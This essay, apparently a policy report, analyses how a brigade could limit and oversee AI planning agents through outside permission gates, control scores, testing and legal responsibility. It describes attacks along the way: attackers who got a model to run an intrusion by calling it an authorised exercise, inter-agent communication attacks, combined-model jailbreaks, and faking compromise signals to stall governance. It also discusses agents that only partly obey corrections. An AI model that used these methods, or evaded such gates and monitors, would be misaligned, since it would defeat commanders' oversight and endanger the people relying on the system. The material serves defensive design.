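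The Air Force already has much of the equipment needed to compare different authority limits. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later Nellis sprint in which crews did baseline runs and then runs with companies' tools, and software showed them measurements of the decision process for each trial. The scenarios included mid-run changes to the rules of engagement. The U.S. Department of War reports that an Air Force human performance unit collected data on workload and teamwork in the July 2025 sprint. Organisers of the next sprint could add a run with the same tool and different authority limits at little extra cost.

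War on the Rocks proposes a longer trial in which the Pentagon would designate one headquarters to test staff designs built around AI. Scale AI, which would gain from more such experiments, complains that the present ones are "fragmented, weakly instrumented" and provide too little comparative evidence. It is clearly right about the lack of comparative evidence. A single headquarters would have no other staff for comparison, but it could switch between two sets of limits on its AI agents from week to week. It should choose the order randomly beforehand, because commanders would otherwise be tempted to tighten the limits in difficult weeks, and the tighter limits would then seem to have caused the delays.

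## Enforcing and testing the limits

Comparing authority limits is useful only if the agent keeps to them. Writing the limits into the agent's instructions doesn't ensure this, because the agent may misread them or an enemy may trick it into ignoring them. It is safer to put a runtime gate, which is a check outside the AI model, between the agent and the systems it uses. The gate permits or blocks an action before the agent carries it out.

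### How an action passes the gate

Suppose that only the gate has the password to the brigade's transport system. The agent can't send an order itself, so it submits each one to the gate:

1. The agent sends a structured request, such as moving 8,000 litres of diesel from the artillery's allocation to 2nd Battalion by road at 2200.
2. The gate compares the request with the written rules. It looks up the action in the brigade's authority table, adds the 8,000 litres to the running total, and checks the age of the stock report and whether the agent's authority has expired.
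3. The gate permits the action, holds it, refers it to a person or blocks it.
4. If the gate permits the action or a person approves it, the gate sends the order itself, so the agent can't change the quantity after the check.
5. The gate logs the request, the version of the rules, the verdict and the name of anyone who approved it.

The gate would refer decisions about the artillery's fuel to the operations officer, permit a normal reorder of rations and block a release of the emergency ammunition. It would hold a request that lacks something expected soon, such as a stock report due in ten minutes. The log should include blocked requests too. If the agent submits a request for the emergency ammunition ten times in one evening, either the brigade has a serious shortage or the agent has misunderstood something.

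Richard and colleagues describe several ways to write the rules. With a constraint language, testers can state exactly which kinds of action need prior authorisation, and a checker enforces that requirement when the model's output becomes a command to another program. In a two-stage design, engineers first prove that the policy has the properties they want, for example that no combination of rules releases the emergency ammunition. The gate then needs only a quick comparison for each action.

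A behavioural contract is looser because it requires compliance only with a stated probability. If the agent complies in 99% of its runs and the brigade starts 40 runs a day, the chance of at least one violation on a given day is about one in three. That may be acceptable for a rule about report format, but not for one about the emergency ammunition.

### Oktenli's case for an outside check

Burak Oktenli's Modern War Institute article proposes three properties for such a mechanism. First, the permission check should sit outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI system doesn't control. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers got a model to do most of the work in an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations by telling it that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. A safeguard inside the model shares the model's blind spots,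 but a planted message can't override a gate that compares quantities with rules.

Oktenli's second property is a pause before any high-stakes action, which ends in inaction if nobody authorises it. Without the pause, a fast system can finish before its supervisor reacts, and the commander then answers for a decision he never made. (For a convoy carrying blood, the brigade's default on no answer may have to be the opposite.)

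The third property is that the agent's freedom to act depends on what is at stake. For example, an agent might collect more sensor data by itself but need a person's approval for a strike. In the brigade, the stakes depend on who loses the fuel.

Oktenli also warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. He presents the three properties as answers to the problems he raises, but none of them requires the gate to check a sequence of actions. A gate with all three could still let the agent drain the artillery's tanks in small transfers, unless the gate also kept a running total.

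An enemy who can't get past an outside gate by argument may still do so by falsifying the stock report it checks. The gate should at least fetch the report directly from the stock system, because a copy supplied by the agent may contain the agent's mistakes.

Oktenli's approach has the advantage that the gate can work without access to the agent's internals. A brigade that buys a commercial agent can't inspect the model, but it can still control which orders reach the transport system.

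### Three broader designs

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, a Brazilian paper, requires human approval before any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems takes effect. It also limits each specialised agent to certain tools and requires every instruction to come from an authenticated source in the chain of command. It cites tests in which attacks on communication between agents succeeded up to 100% of the time without adequate safeguards.

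A queue could form if this gate sent every convoy to a person. The proposed test of a prototype in a simulated joint exercise could detect one, since it would measure the time to approval, along with how often people override the agent and how much sooner the options appear.

A gate can also be in the wrong hands. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, point out that a supplier can change its model, the requests the model refuses or the terms of access. Any of these changes could alter a commander's options without anyone touching the gate. Wei and Shu want the state to own the rules, the logs and the final approval, and to treat commercial models as replaceable parts. They say that preserving human authority requires four properties:

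- Contestability means that authorised staff can reject an output without disrupting the workflow.
- Traceability means that they can see which model, version, data and rules produced it.
- An escalation structure automatically sends ambiguous or high-consequence cases to a higher level of review.
- Non-self-execution means that the model's output can't directly trigger a consequential action.

The Brazilian gate keeps the software from executing its own proposals, but it doesn't guarantee contestability. If the operations officer refuses the fuel transfer and the software has no other plan ready, the brigade is left without a plan.

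Wei and Shu would also let the armed forces pin a model to one version and go back to an earlier one. Pinning would prevent a supplier's update from changing the brigade's agent between Monday's tests and Thursday's attack. But a pinned model also keeps any security flaws the update would have fixed.

*The Controllability Trap* measures how much control people still have while the agent is working. It uses six measures, each with a maximum of 1:

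- how closely the agent's interpretation of its instructions matches what the operators meant
- how far it changes its behaviour when someone corrects it
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how much of its irreversibility budget remains
- how recently it synchronised with its operator
- what share of the agents in a group still respond and behave coherently.

The most original of these is a ratio that measures the effect of a correction. It divides the change in the agent's behaviour by the change the operator wanted. If an officer tells the agent to cut a delivery by 1,000 litres and it cuts 400, the ratio is 0.4. To pass certification, an agent would need at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones. During a mission, operators would also issue small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders, to check that the agent still obeys.

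The lowest of the six measures becomes the overall score, which determines the agent's authority:

| Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue normally |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, with more frequent checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect itself, and ask before any other action |
| Below 0.2 | Follow a preset safe behaviour |

In the paper's hypothetical mission, false sensor data misleads several of eight surveillance drones. One of them then only partly follows a correction, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.58. The system limits all eight to reversible actions until the commander resets that drone's beliefs.

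The scoring is flawed because ordinary use of the irreversibility budget lowers the score. Once an agent has used more than 40% of its budget, the score falls below 0.6 and the agent may take only reversible actions, so it can never use the rest. If each detour uses 0.2, a brigade agent with a budget of 1 would have to stop after the third detour, even though its budget covers five.

The invented mission is also inconsistent with the scoring. The overall score is the lowest of six measures, one of which is the remaining budget. That measure is 0.71 after 33 minutes, yet the overall score reaches 0.86 at 45 minutes. This is possible only if the commander more than doubled the budget, which the scenario doesn't mention. Enforcing the budget separately and leaving it out of the score would be simpler.

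An enemy could also lower the score, for example by faking signs that a sensor has been compromised, so that the agents stop doing useful work. *The Controllability Trap* calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random.

All four designs are untested proposals. Oktenli reports no test, the Brazilian researchers have no prototype, and *The Controllability Trap* acknowledges that its measures still need calibration. Wei and Shu call their argument "conceptual rather than experimental" and withhold the internal mechanisms as trade secrets, so nobody could reproduce their system from the paper. Anthropic's automatic check on programming agents is closer to a tested gate.

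### What a gate cannot do

A gate can't turn a vague intent into exact rules. Richard and colleagues note that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property a tester has to prove, so they recommend formal rules only for the outer limits of an agent's behaviour. For example, a gate can't check "keep the guns able to move", but it can check that no transfer leaves the artillery with less than 8,000 litres. Somebody has to choose that number, and it will be wrong if the guns have to move twice. The agent could also satisfy the rule by leaving 8,000 litres at a fuel point that the guns can't reach.

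A gate that checks each step in isolation cannot detect problems that emerge only over a series of steps. Running totals and rules about sequence help it enforce limits on cumulative quantities and the order of actions. For instance, the gate could require a route check before every dispatch, however the agent words its requests. But these rules catch only the patterns that someone thought to specify.

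Omissions are harder still. If the agent never consults the battalion that reports by radio, the gate has no request to check.

A second AI model could read and judge the whole trajectory. Richard and colleagues report that in the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can also change when testers reword the scoring instructions without changing the meaning. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certification. A brigade could use one to pick out trajectories for an officer to read, but it shouldn't let the judge decide whether to open the gate.

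### What testing can still support

Someone also has to test the agent before trusting it with the actions the gate permits. Richard and colleagues base this testing on an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them. A brigade might claim that its agent never takes supplies from the main effort without asking, and offer 500 simulated decisions as evidence. It would then have to argue that the agent's behaviour in simulation is a good guide to its behaviour in real operations. Richard and colleagues consider this argument the weakest part of an assurance case for agents.

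A review of 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, identified 240 testing practices. Between them, these practices rely on eight assumptions about the system being tested, and agents weaken all of them.

| What established tests assume | What can happen in the brigade |
|---|---|
| Testers can group similar behaviour and test one case from each group | Moving a maintenance unit and removing a screening unit look like the same action |
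| Testers know what information the system will receive | The agent chooses which reports to read |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | An update lets the agent reassign drivers |
| Repeated runs are samples of one stable process | A small early difference sends the fuel by another road |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows every day |
| The goal stays the same | The agent changes its priorities during the operation |
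| Parts behave predictably once combined | Three sound plans use different start times |
| A person can understand the system and step in | The officer gets forty requests an hour |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "the system is safe for command and control". They identify ten narrower claims that testers could support if the methods mature.

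Three of the claims are about specifying what the agent should do. Testers could show that the agent has a limited role under stated conditions, that they can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks fine, and that a check tests high-consequence actions against rules before the agent takes them.

Another three are about changes over time. Testers would have to distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. They would also have to trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified. Finally, they would have to show that a correction reaches every relevant part of the agent's memory in time for the mission.

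The other four, which are about agents working together, require testers to explain why the combined system behaves differently from its parts, observe the messages between agents, trace a failure to its source, and detect abilities or goals that appear only when the agents are combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, though each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment didn't use a military system, but it is a good reason to test the brigade's agents together.

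Before testing any of these claims, the brigade needs to know how much its agent's performance varies from run to run. According to Richard and colleagues, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than run-to-run variation. If the agent's delivery times vary by an hour between identical runs, a ten-minute improvement in a test is weak evidence of a real gain.

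The study covers public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and informal practice on test ranges rarely appears in print. Richard and colleagues mostly inferred how agents weaken the assumptions and ran no experiments of their own. They interviewed about a dozen experts, chosen partly through personal relationships. Many of the methods they suggest come from preprints or other industries, and nobody has validated them in military command.

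None of the ten claims covers whether a person can supervise the agent, because Richard and colleagues left this question for later research. This matters in a headquarters because the gate's "refer" verdict is useful only if the person who receives the request really checks it.

### A change that leaves the version number alone

An agent's accumulated memory can make its test results out of date. In Richard and colleagues' warship scenario, the agent's memory carries over when one officer hands the watch to the next, and it doesn't distinguish what the sensors reported from what the agent inferred from those reports.

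Suppose that at 0200 the radar shows a slow vessel near a fishing ground, and the agent infers that it is a trawler. The officer who takes over at 0800 sees "trawler" in the picture and has no reason to doubt it. By the afternoon the agent has stopped asking aircraft to look at the vessel because it treats trawlers as harmless, even though nobody on board has confirmed by sight that the vessel is one.

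The agent's behaviour has changed, but its model and software version are still the ones that passed the tests, so the records show no change. Current practice requires new tests only after a declared change, so the agent is not retested. Wiping its memory at every handover would restore the tested state, but the ships use the agent because it retains that memory.

The same thing could happen to the brigade's agent. After three weeks, it might have learned that the artillery often leaves fuel uncollected and begun to treat that fuel as spare.

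One remedy is to label each item in memory with its source when the agent creates it, so that an officer can tell a radar report from a guess. Richard and colleagues say that developers rarely record the source. Testers can also change one remembered item and nothing else, and compare the agent's behaviour with that of a copy without memory. If the copy leaves the artillery's fuel alone and the agent does not, the memory is probably the cause.

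A correction to the entry also has to reach any copies, because the agent may already have put "trawler" in a summary or passed it to another agent.

A headquarters can detect such changes by keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with the model, settings and starting memory it had when it passed its tests. The staff regularly give both versions the same sample of real tasks and compare the results. Somebody has to examine any differences, because they may be faults or may reflect something useful the working agent has learned.

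Small changes take a lot of data to detect. Suppose the twin refers 10% of its decisions to a person, and the working agent now refers only 5%. If the decisions are independent, the staff would have to run about 430 through each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A weekly check of 50 decisions would usually miss it. But because the twin doesn't change, it avoids a problem with monitors that keep updating their baseline, which can end up treating a gradual decline as normal.

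### Qualifying agents like soldiers

US Army Cyber Command provides a real example of granting authority in stages. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, builds agents for jobs that people already do, such as data engineer or network analyst. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that training agents to copy human workflows took about 45 days.

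According to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*, an agent must have its job qualification approved before it gets a mission. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents then work in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and later on the Army's own network. Daily human checks and retraining continue until the governance board lets an agent do a task unsupervised. Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), says no agent may yet accept operational risk by itself.

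This is a sensible order, and it makes the board responsible for decisions that would otherwise depend on the software's default settings. But a qualification designed for people can leave out much that everyone knows. An agent should therefore be tested on things a supply officer needn't be, such as whether it would strand the artillery to save a battalion three hours.

Retraining an agent to correct one fault can create another, whereas a soldier who learns from a mistake usually keeps her other skills. The agent should therefore retake its entire qualification after each retraining.

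The daily checks may be hard to keep up. Ceder reports Eubank's claim that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Even if checking takes only a tenth as long as doing the work, an officer would need more than two weeks to check those two days of output. The checkers presumably look at samples or final results, so the choice of sample matters.

Eubank also said that no agent had strayed yet. This is encouraging, but Eubank is the officer in charge of the programme, and the public accounts don't define "strayed". Another project suggests a different attitude to oversight. An offensive tool that the command is developing "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to its project page, as reported in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

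A board needs a standard for deciding when to give an agent more freedom. If people check 300 tasks of the same kind and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the checkers catch only half the errors, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 2%. The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of tasks, so success with routine network scans wouldn't justify letting an agent disconnect a headquarters from the network.

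The Army is also buying agents that can act against intruders. MeriTalk reports that the first awards in the Army's Project Griffin are for software that responds autonomously within parameters set by a human operator. Those parameters limit the software's authority, and a gate could enforce them.

### Widening, narrowing and expiry

A brigade can write its rules for changing an agent's authority in the same way as the original limits:

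| Event | Effect on the agent's authority | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Officers find no errors in 300 route changes that needed approval | The commander may allow similar changes without approval | Officers keep checking a sample |
| The agent ignores a correction | It may take only reversible actions | An officer finds the cause and retests it |
| It behaves differently from its frozen twin | It must ask before irreversible actions | The staff explain the difference |
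| The supplier replaces the model | All authority to act lapses | The agent retakes every test |
| The brigade adds a subagent | The subagent gets no authority yet | The staff test all the agents together |
| The operation order ends | All authority expires | The commander renews it in the next order |

Aviation and nuclear power offer precedents for recertifying a system after its behaviour changes, even without a new software version. Richard and colleagues also cite the medical device industry, where a manufacturer can get advance approval for a limited range of modifications. A brigade could similarly let its technical staff update the road map without retesting the agent, but a new model would always require full tests.

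Adding a subagent calls for new tests of the whole system, even if the subagent has passed its own tests. A new route planner might be accurate by itself but describe roads in a way that the supply agent misreads.

An agent should lose authority faster than it regains it. The gate can cut off an agent's access at once, but somebody should find out what went wrong before restoring it. Under the scheme in *The Controllability Trap*, an agent whose score moves between 0.59 and 0.61 would repeatedly lose and regain the right to take irreversible actions. To prevent this, a brigade could restrict the agent when its score falls below 0.6 and restore its authority only after the score has stayed above 0.7 for an hour.

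When an agent's authority is narrowed, it sends more requests to people, probably during a crisis, when the reviewer is already busy. The rules should therefore also specify what work the agent will stop doing. For example, the agent could stop proposing minor reorders, so the operations officer sees only the requests that affect Thursday's attack.

The hardest limit to set is how much an agent's behaviour may change before its authority lapses. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue, and a brigade will have to start with a guess and revise it after exercises. They recommend assigning an expiry condition and an owner to any uncertainty that testing can't remove. In a brigade, the supply officer could be the owner and would have to renew the agent's authority by a set date or let it lapse.

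## Law, policy and responsibility

An officer who renews an agent's authority does so mostly under the brigade's own rules. American policy regulates autonomous weapons in some detail but covers software that plans convoys in much less. That software is also subject to general principles and to older law on spending, contracts and medical transport, written without AI in mind.

### Directive 3000.09

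The main American rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That standard is looser than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand or stay in the loop. Someone can assess the situation and launch the weapon, which then acts on its own. Nor is there an agreed definition of an appropriate level of human judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats described the standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the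 circumstances. If the standard applied to supply, a commander who switched the agent on for Thursday's attack could probably claim to have exercised judgment over every convoy it sent.

The standard doesn't apply to supply, however. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover the brigade's agent, even when the agent allocates ammunition to the guns. It also excludes unarmed platforms, such as a self-driving truck that carries the ammunition, and cyber capabilities, which probably include the agents at Army Cyber Command.

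The boundary is less clear for an agent that helps to plan attacks. According to Just Security, it is uncertain how the Pentagon's definitions would classify agents that propose courses of action to a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change wouldn't cover an agent that plans the supply of fuel and trucks unless it also planned strikes.

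Some useful rules don't apply to systems outside the directive. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission or environment requires new approval. A weapon must also keep each engagement within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or ask its operator before continuing. This last rule both limits the weapon's authority and sets a trigger for escalation, and a brigade could copy most of it for deliveries.

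The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revised version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to consult.

### Rules that do reach a supply agent

Trump's order was part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across national security, not just in weapons. AI that the armed forces adopt must be "controllable", meaning people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action. A supply officer who reads the agent's log every evening and tightens its limits when necessary might satisfy this, so the memorandum doesn't require approval beforehand. It also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software can't be a link in it. An order that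 an agent sends must therefore be a person's order, but the memorandum doesn't specify which person's.

It also called for a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, again within 90 days. An older definition in federal law determines whether that policy would cover the brigade's agent. National security systems include those used to command and control forces, those that handle classified information, and those critical to a military mission. The mission-critical category excludes routine business applications, and the law lists logistics as an example. The same resupply agent could therefore be covered on a secret network but exempt on an unclassified one.

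The Pentagon's principles for AI are broader but weaker. Its five ethical principles, adopted in 2020, make personnel responsible for the AI they use and call for well-defined uses and a way to switch systems off. A 2021 memo added six tenets of "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, pointed out that the memo is "not a department instruction".

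KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that helps teams follow the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. UA.News' *GAO* relays that 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, and that the working council had no charter defining its authority. In August 2025, the Pentagon had also moved the parent office under the research and engineering chief, which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital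 and AI Officer (CDAO)* calls "an effective demotion".

The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 makes one leader accountable for delivering each of its seven projects, but not for what an agent does in a headquarters. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy in the same month requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The policy removes restrictions that a supplier might have imposed on the use of its models in logistics. Because there is also so little law on what a supply agent may do, the commander's written limits may be almost the only ones left.

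Congress has concentrated on models. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models and oversee their use, and to have a common assessment framework by June 2027. A brigade could use these assessments to judge whether the model inside its agent is any good, but they won't settle what the agent is allowed to do, such as whether it may divert the artillery's fuel.

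One new instruction is much more specific, but it covers software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 a person has had to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions, and teams have had to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If the brigade's agent writes a script that controls how the transport system dispatches trucks, somebody may have to approve the script, but the instruction doesn't require anyone to approve each dispatch.

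American allies have their own versions:

- **The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy**, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, explicitly includes decision-support systems. It asks for senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training against automation bias, and auditable documentation. It isn't legally binding.
- **JSP 936**, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI throughout defence. Each major organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess and document ethical risks, with more senior approval for the riskiest projects.
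- **NATO's principles of responsible use**, adopted in 2021, call for lawfulness, traceability and "clear human responsibility". They leave it to each nation to decide who that human is.

| Rule | Covers a supply agent? | Who may authorise the agent? | When must it ask a person? | What record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Senior officials, for weapons | When a weapon can't keep to its limits | Auditable technology and data, for weapons |
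| NSPM-11 | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Left to a later policy |
| AI Acceleration Strategy | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | None of an agent's decisions |
| 2026 authorisation act | Yes, through its model | Not specified | Not specified | Assessments of models |
| Political Declaration | Yes, but not binding | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Not specified | Auditable documentation |
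| JSP 936 | Yes | Depends on the project's risk | Not specified for single decisions | Risk assessments |
| NATO principles | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Traceability in general |

JSP 936 comes closest to what a headquarters needs, because it attaches a named post to the AI. But approving a project is different from approving each action the agent takes. None of these rules identifies who in a brigade may let an agent move 8,000 litres of diesel, so the commander has to name that person in the authority table.

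### Older law, and when a lawyer should look

Some rules that long predate AI agents specify who may authorise a supply decision. In the United States, only a contracting officer, or someone acting under that officer's authority, can commit the government to a purchase. If the brigade's agent orders diesel from a local firm without such authority, the order doesn't bind the government unless an authorised official later ratifies it. The brigade commander can't give the agent this authority by marking the purchase "act", because he can't delegate a power he doesn't have.

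The law of war also applies to logistics. Suppose the agent needs six vehicles to move shells, and its software lists six empty ambulances beside the ammunition point as vehicles with spare capacity. An ambulance that carries ammunition can lose its legal protection from attack, and using the red cross emblem to shield the shells is itself a violation. Similarly, an occupying army may take local food or medical supplies only after considering civilians' needs, which a stock table doesn't record.

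Two kinds of legal review are relevant. The first examines a weapon before a state uses it. Parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, must check whether using any new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States isn't a party, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Although software that forecasts fuel needs clearly isn't a weapon, software that chooses targets is arguably a means of warfare, and it would be prudent to review it as one.

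The second kind of review covers the plan. Military lawyers already advise commanders on operations, and their advice is still necessary when software drafts the order. A lawyer can't read every request when forty arrive each hour, so it makes more sense for the lawyer to review the authority table before the commander signs it. The table can then require the agent to ask before taking any action that affects medical vehicles, civilian property, prisoners' supplies or another nation's stocks. If an update lets the agent recommend targets, it needs a weapons review as well as an amended table.

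Under Hegseth's recent memo on counter-drone equipment, the legal review a system gets depends on whether it is classed as a weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days, and equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not undergo extensive review. The memo covers only counter-drone equipment, but suppliers of planning software have the same reason to avoid the word "weapon".

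The memo also assigns every approval step an owner, a deadline and an escalation route, and a headquarters could do the same for its agent's requests. The headquarters should be more cautious about copying the memo's requirement for a signed explanation of every rejection, because that would discourage staff from refusing requests.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters for unmanned systems, US Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. Despite its name, the command looks unlikely to change who may authorise a planning agent. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes its mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The "service-like authorities" the command seeks would presumably resemble those the Army or Navy uses to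 buy equipment and train people. A brigade commander would still get his authority over the brigade's trucks from his own chain of command.

The command also doesn't fully exist yet. The Pentagon wants it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, but creating a new combatant command requires legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is doubtful. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo that Vincent obtained. He can delegate only powers he already has, and the memo doesn't list them.

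Doctrine is the most likely way for such a command to affect planning agents. In June, before Hegseth's announcement, a Senate committee approved a draft that would create a robotics and autonomous systems command, whose responsibilities would include developing doctrine. If that doctrine covered software as well as drones, it could influence the limits that brigades write, though the commander would still sign them.

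### When a battalion runs out of fuel

"Command responsibility" has two meanings. In international criminal law, a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This sense requires a crime, so it would not normally apply if a unit ran out of fuel. In everyday military use, the term means that a commander remains responsible to his superiors for what he delegates, even if there was no crime and often even if he was not personally at fault.

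Suppose 1st Battalion is the one whose fuel figures arrive by radio and wait for a clerk to enter them. At 1800 on Wednesday the stock table shows that it has 14,000 litres. That figure is 23 hours old, within the agent's 24-hour limit for reports. The agent forecasts that the battalion has enough fuel and reorders the normal daily amount. It switches a fuel convoy to a cleared but longer route and reports the change. It also sends 2nd Battalion 4,000 litres of unallocated fuel, which is below the agent's 5,000-litre limit. The authority table permits all of this. But 1st Battalion has been driving all day and has only 5,000 litres left, and its vehicles stop at 0300 on Thursday, before the attack.

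Everyone involved has a reasonable defence. The clerk had no deadline for entering the figures. The supply officer read the convoy report, which was correct and didn't mention 1st Battalion. The technical staff had chosen the 24-hour limit because it worked in exercises, and the commander signed the table on their advice.

The commander still answers for the failure, and his superior can remove him without proving that he was careless. Punishing somebody for neglect of duty is harder, because an investigator has to find a duty the person neglected. Here nobody had a duty to check whether 1st Battalion had its fuel. A human supply section might have had no such written duty either, but a sergeant who knew the battalion had been on the road since dawn would probably have called.

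The brigade can prevent this by making a person responsible for the result as well as for the agent's limits. For example, the supply officer could have to ensure that no battalion falls below a day's fuel, whatever the stock table shows. She would then have a reason to call 1st Battalion on Wednesday evening, and an investigator could ask whether she did. If she has no time to call, the commander is at fault for assigning her a duty she can't perform.

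The verdict also depends on what people knew. The commander is much more to blame if he had read that the agent ignored radio reports in last month's exercise than if the problem was new. An investigator can establish this only if the brigade kept the exercise report. Reconstructing what happened on Wednesday also requires a log that shows how old the agent's figure was when the agent used it.

### Does command responsibility leave a gap?

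Those who think the existing rules on responsibility are enough can point out that commanders have always answered for decisions they didn't make. A colonel can't observe a lieutenant's reasoning any better than a model's, so if a lieutenant's mistake doesn't excuse the colonel, an agent's shouldn't either. Special rules for AI might weaken commanders' responsibility by letting them blame the supplier or the office that certified the software.

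This is broadly the American approach. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes NSPM-11 as placing accountability within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The memorandum's text is narrower than that. Its clause on commanders makes them accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy but does not mention plans that fail.

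The opposing view is that some failures leave nobody who deserves the blame. In an example from Just Security, a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular tank formation. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives, so the swarm searches for individual tanks instead and violates the law of war. It is unclear whether or how anyone could hold the commander responsible, since he approved a different attack. The criminal doctrine of command responsibility fits poorly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one.

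Holding a superior responsible for a subordinate is also easier to justify when the subordinate is held responsible too. A lieutenant who misreads an order has to explain himself and may lose his career, so he has a strong reason to be careful. An agent faces no such consequences, and all the blame passes to people who may have had little control over it. For example, a supplier might change the model overnight. NSPM-11 is meant to prevent suppliers from making material changes without the government's knowledge and approval, but an office in Washington may approve a change that the brigade never hears about.

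The two sides are partly answering different questions. Existing rules on responsibility identify who must answer for an empty fuel tank. They don't ensure that this person could have prevented it, and they may not produce a criminal defendant when a weapon kills unlawfully. In supply, the gap exists mostly because nobody assigned the duties or kept the records, and a headquarters can fix both without new law. The swarm is harder because careful records would show what happened but wouldn't make anyone guilty of a crime.

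Congress might require better records. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 authorisation act would make the Pentagon record how autonomous systems select targets and collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The two chambers had still not agreed on a text in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A brigade can start its own list of near misses now, beginning with any case in which a battalion came within two hours of running dry.

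### One nation's agent in a shared system

Responsibility is harder to trace in a coalition. Suppose the brigade is American, 3rd Battalion is Dutch, and a British unit contributes an agent that plans routes. At home, this agent suggested routes to a British transport officer, who decided whether to use them. In the shared system, its routes go straight to the American supply agent, which treats every route it receives as cleared and sends Dutch trucks down one of them.

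The British agent runs the same software and produces the same kind of output as before, but its suggestions now work as clearances, a use that nobody in Britain approved. The British officer's judgment is no longer part of the process, although nobody decided to remove it.

NATO members normally keep full command of their troops and lend the alliance's commanders only part of it, often for particular tasks. They can also attach caveats, which restrict how others may use their forces. Suppose a Dutch caveat requires a Dutch officer to approve any uncleared route, but nobody entered it into the American agent's rules, and a truck in the convoy hits a mine. Three nations can then claim the right to investigate. The American commander answers for sending the convoy, the Dutch must explain why their caveat never reached the system, and the British have to show what they told their partners about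 the agent. Britain may also refuse to release the agent's log if the routes relied on secret intelligence, in which case no investigator would see the full record of what the agent did.

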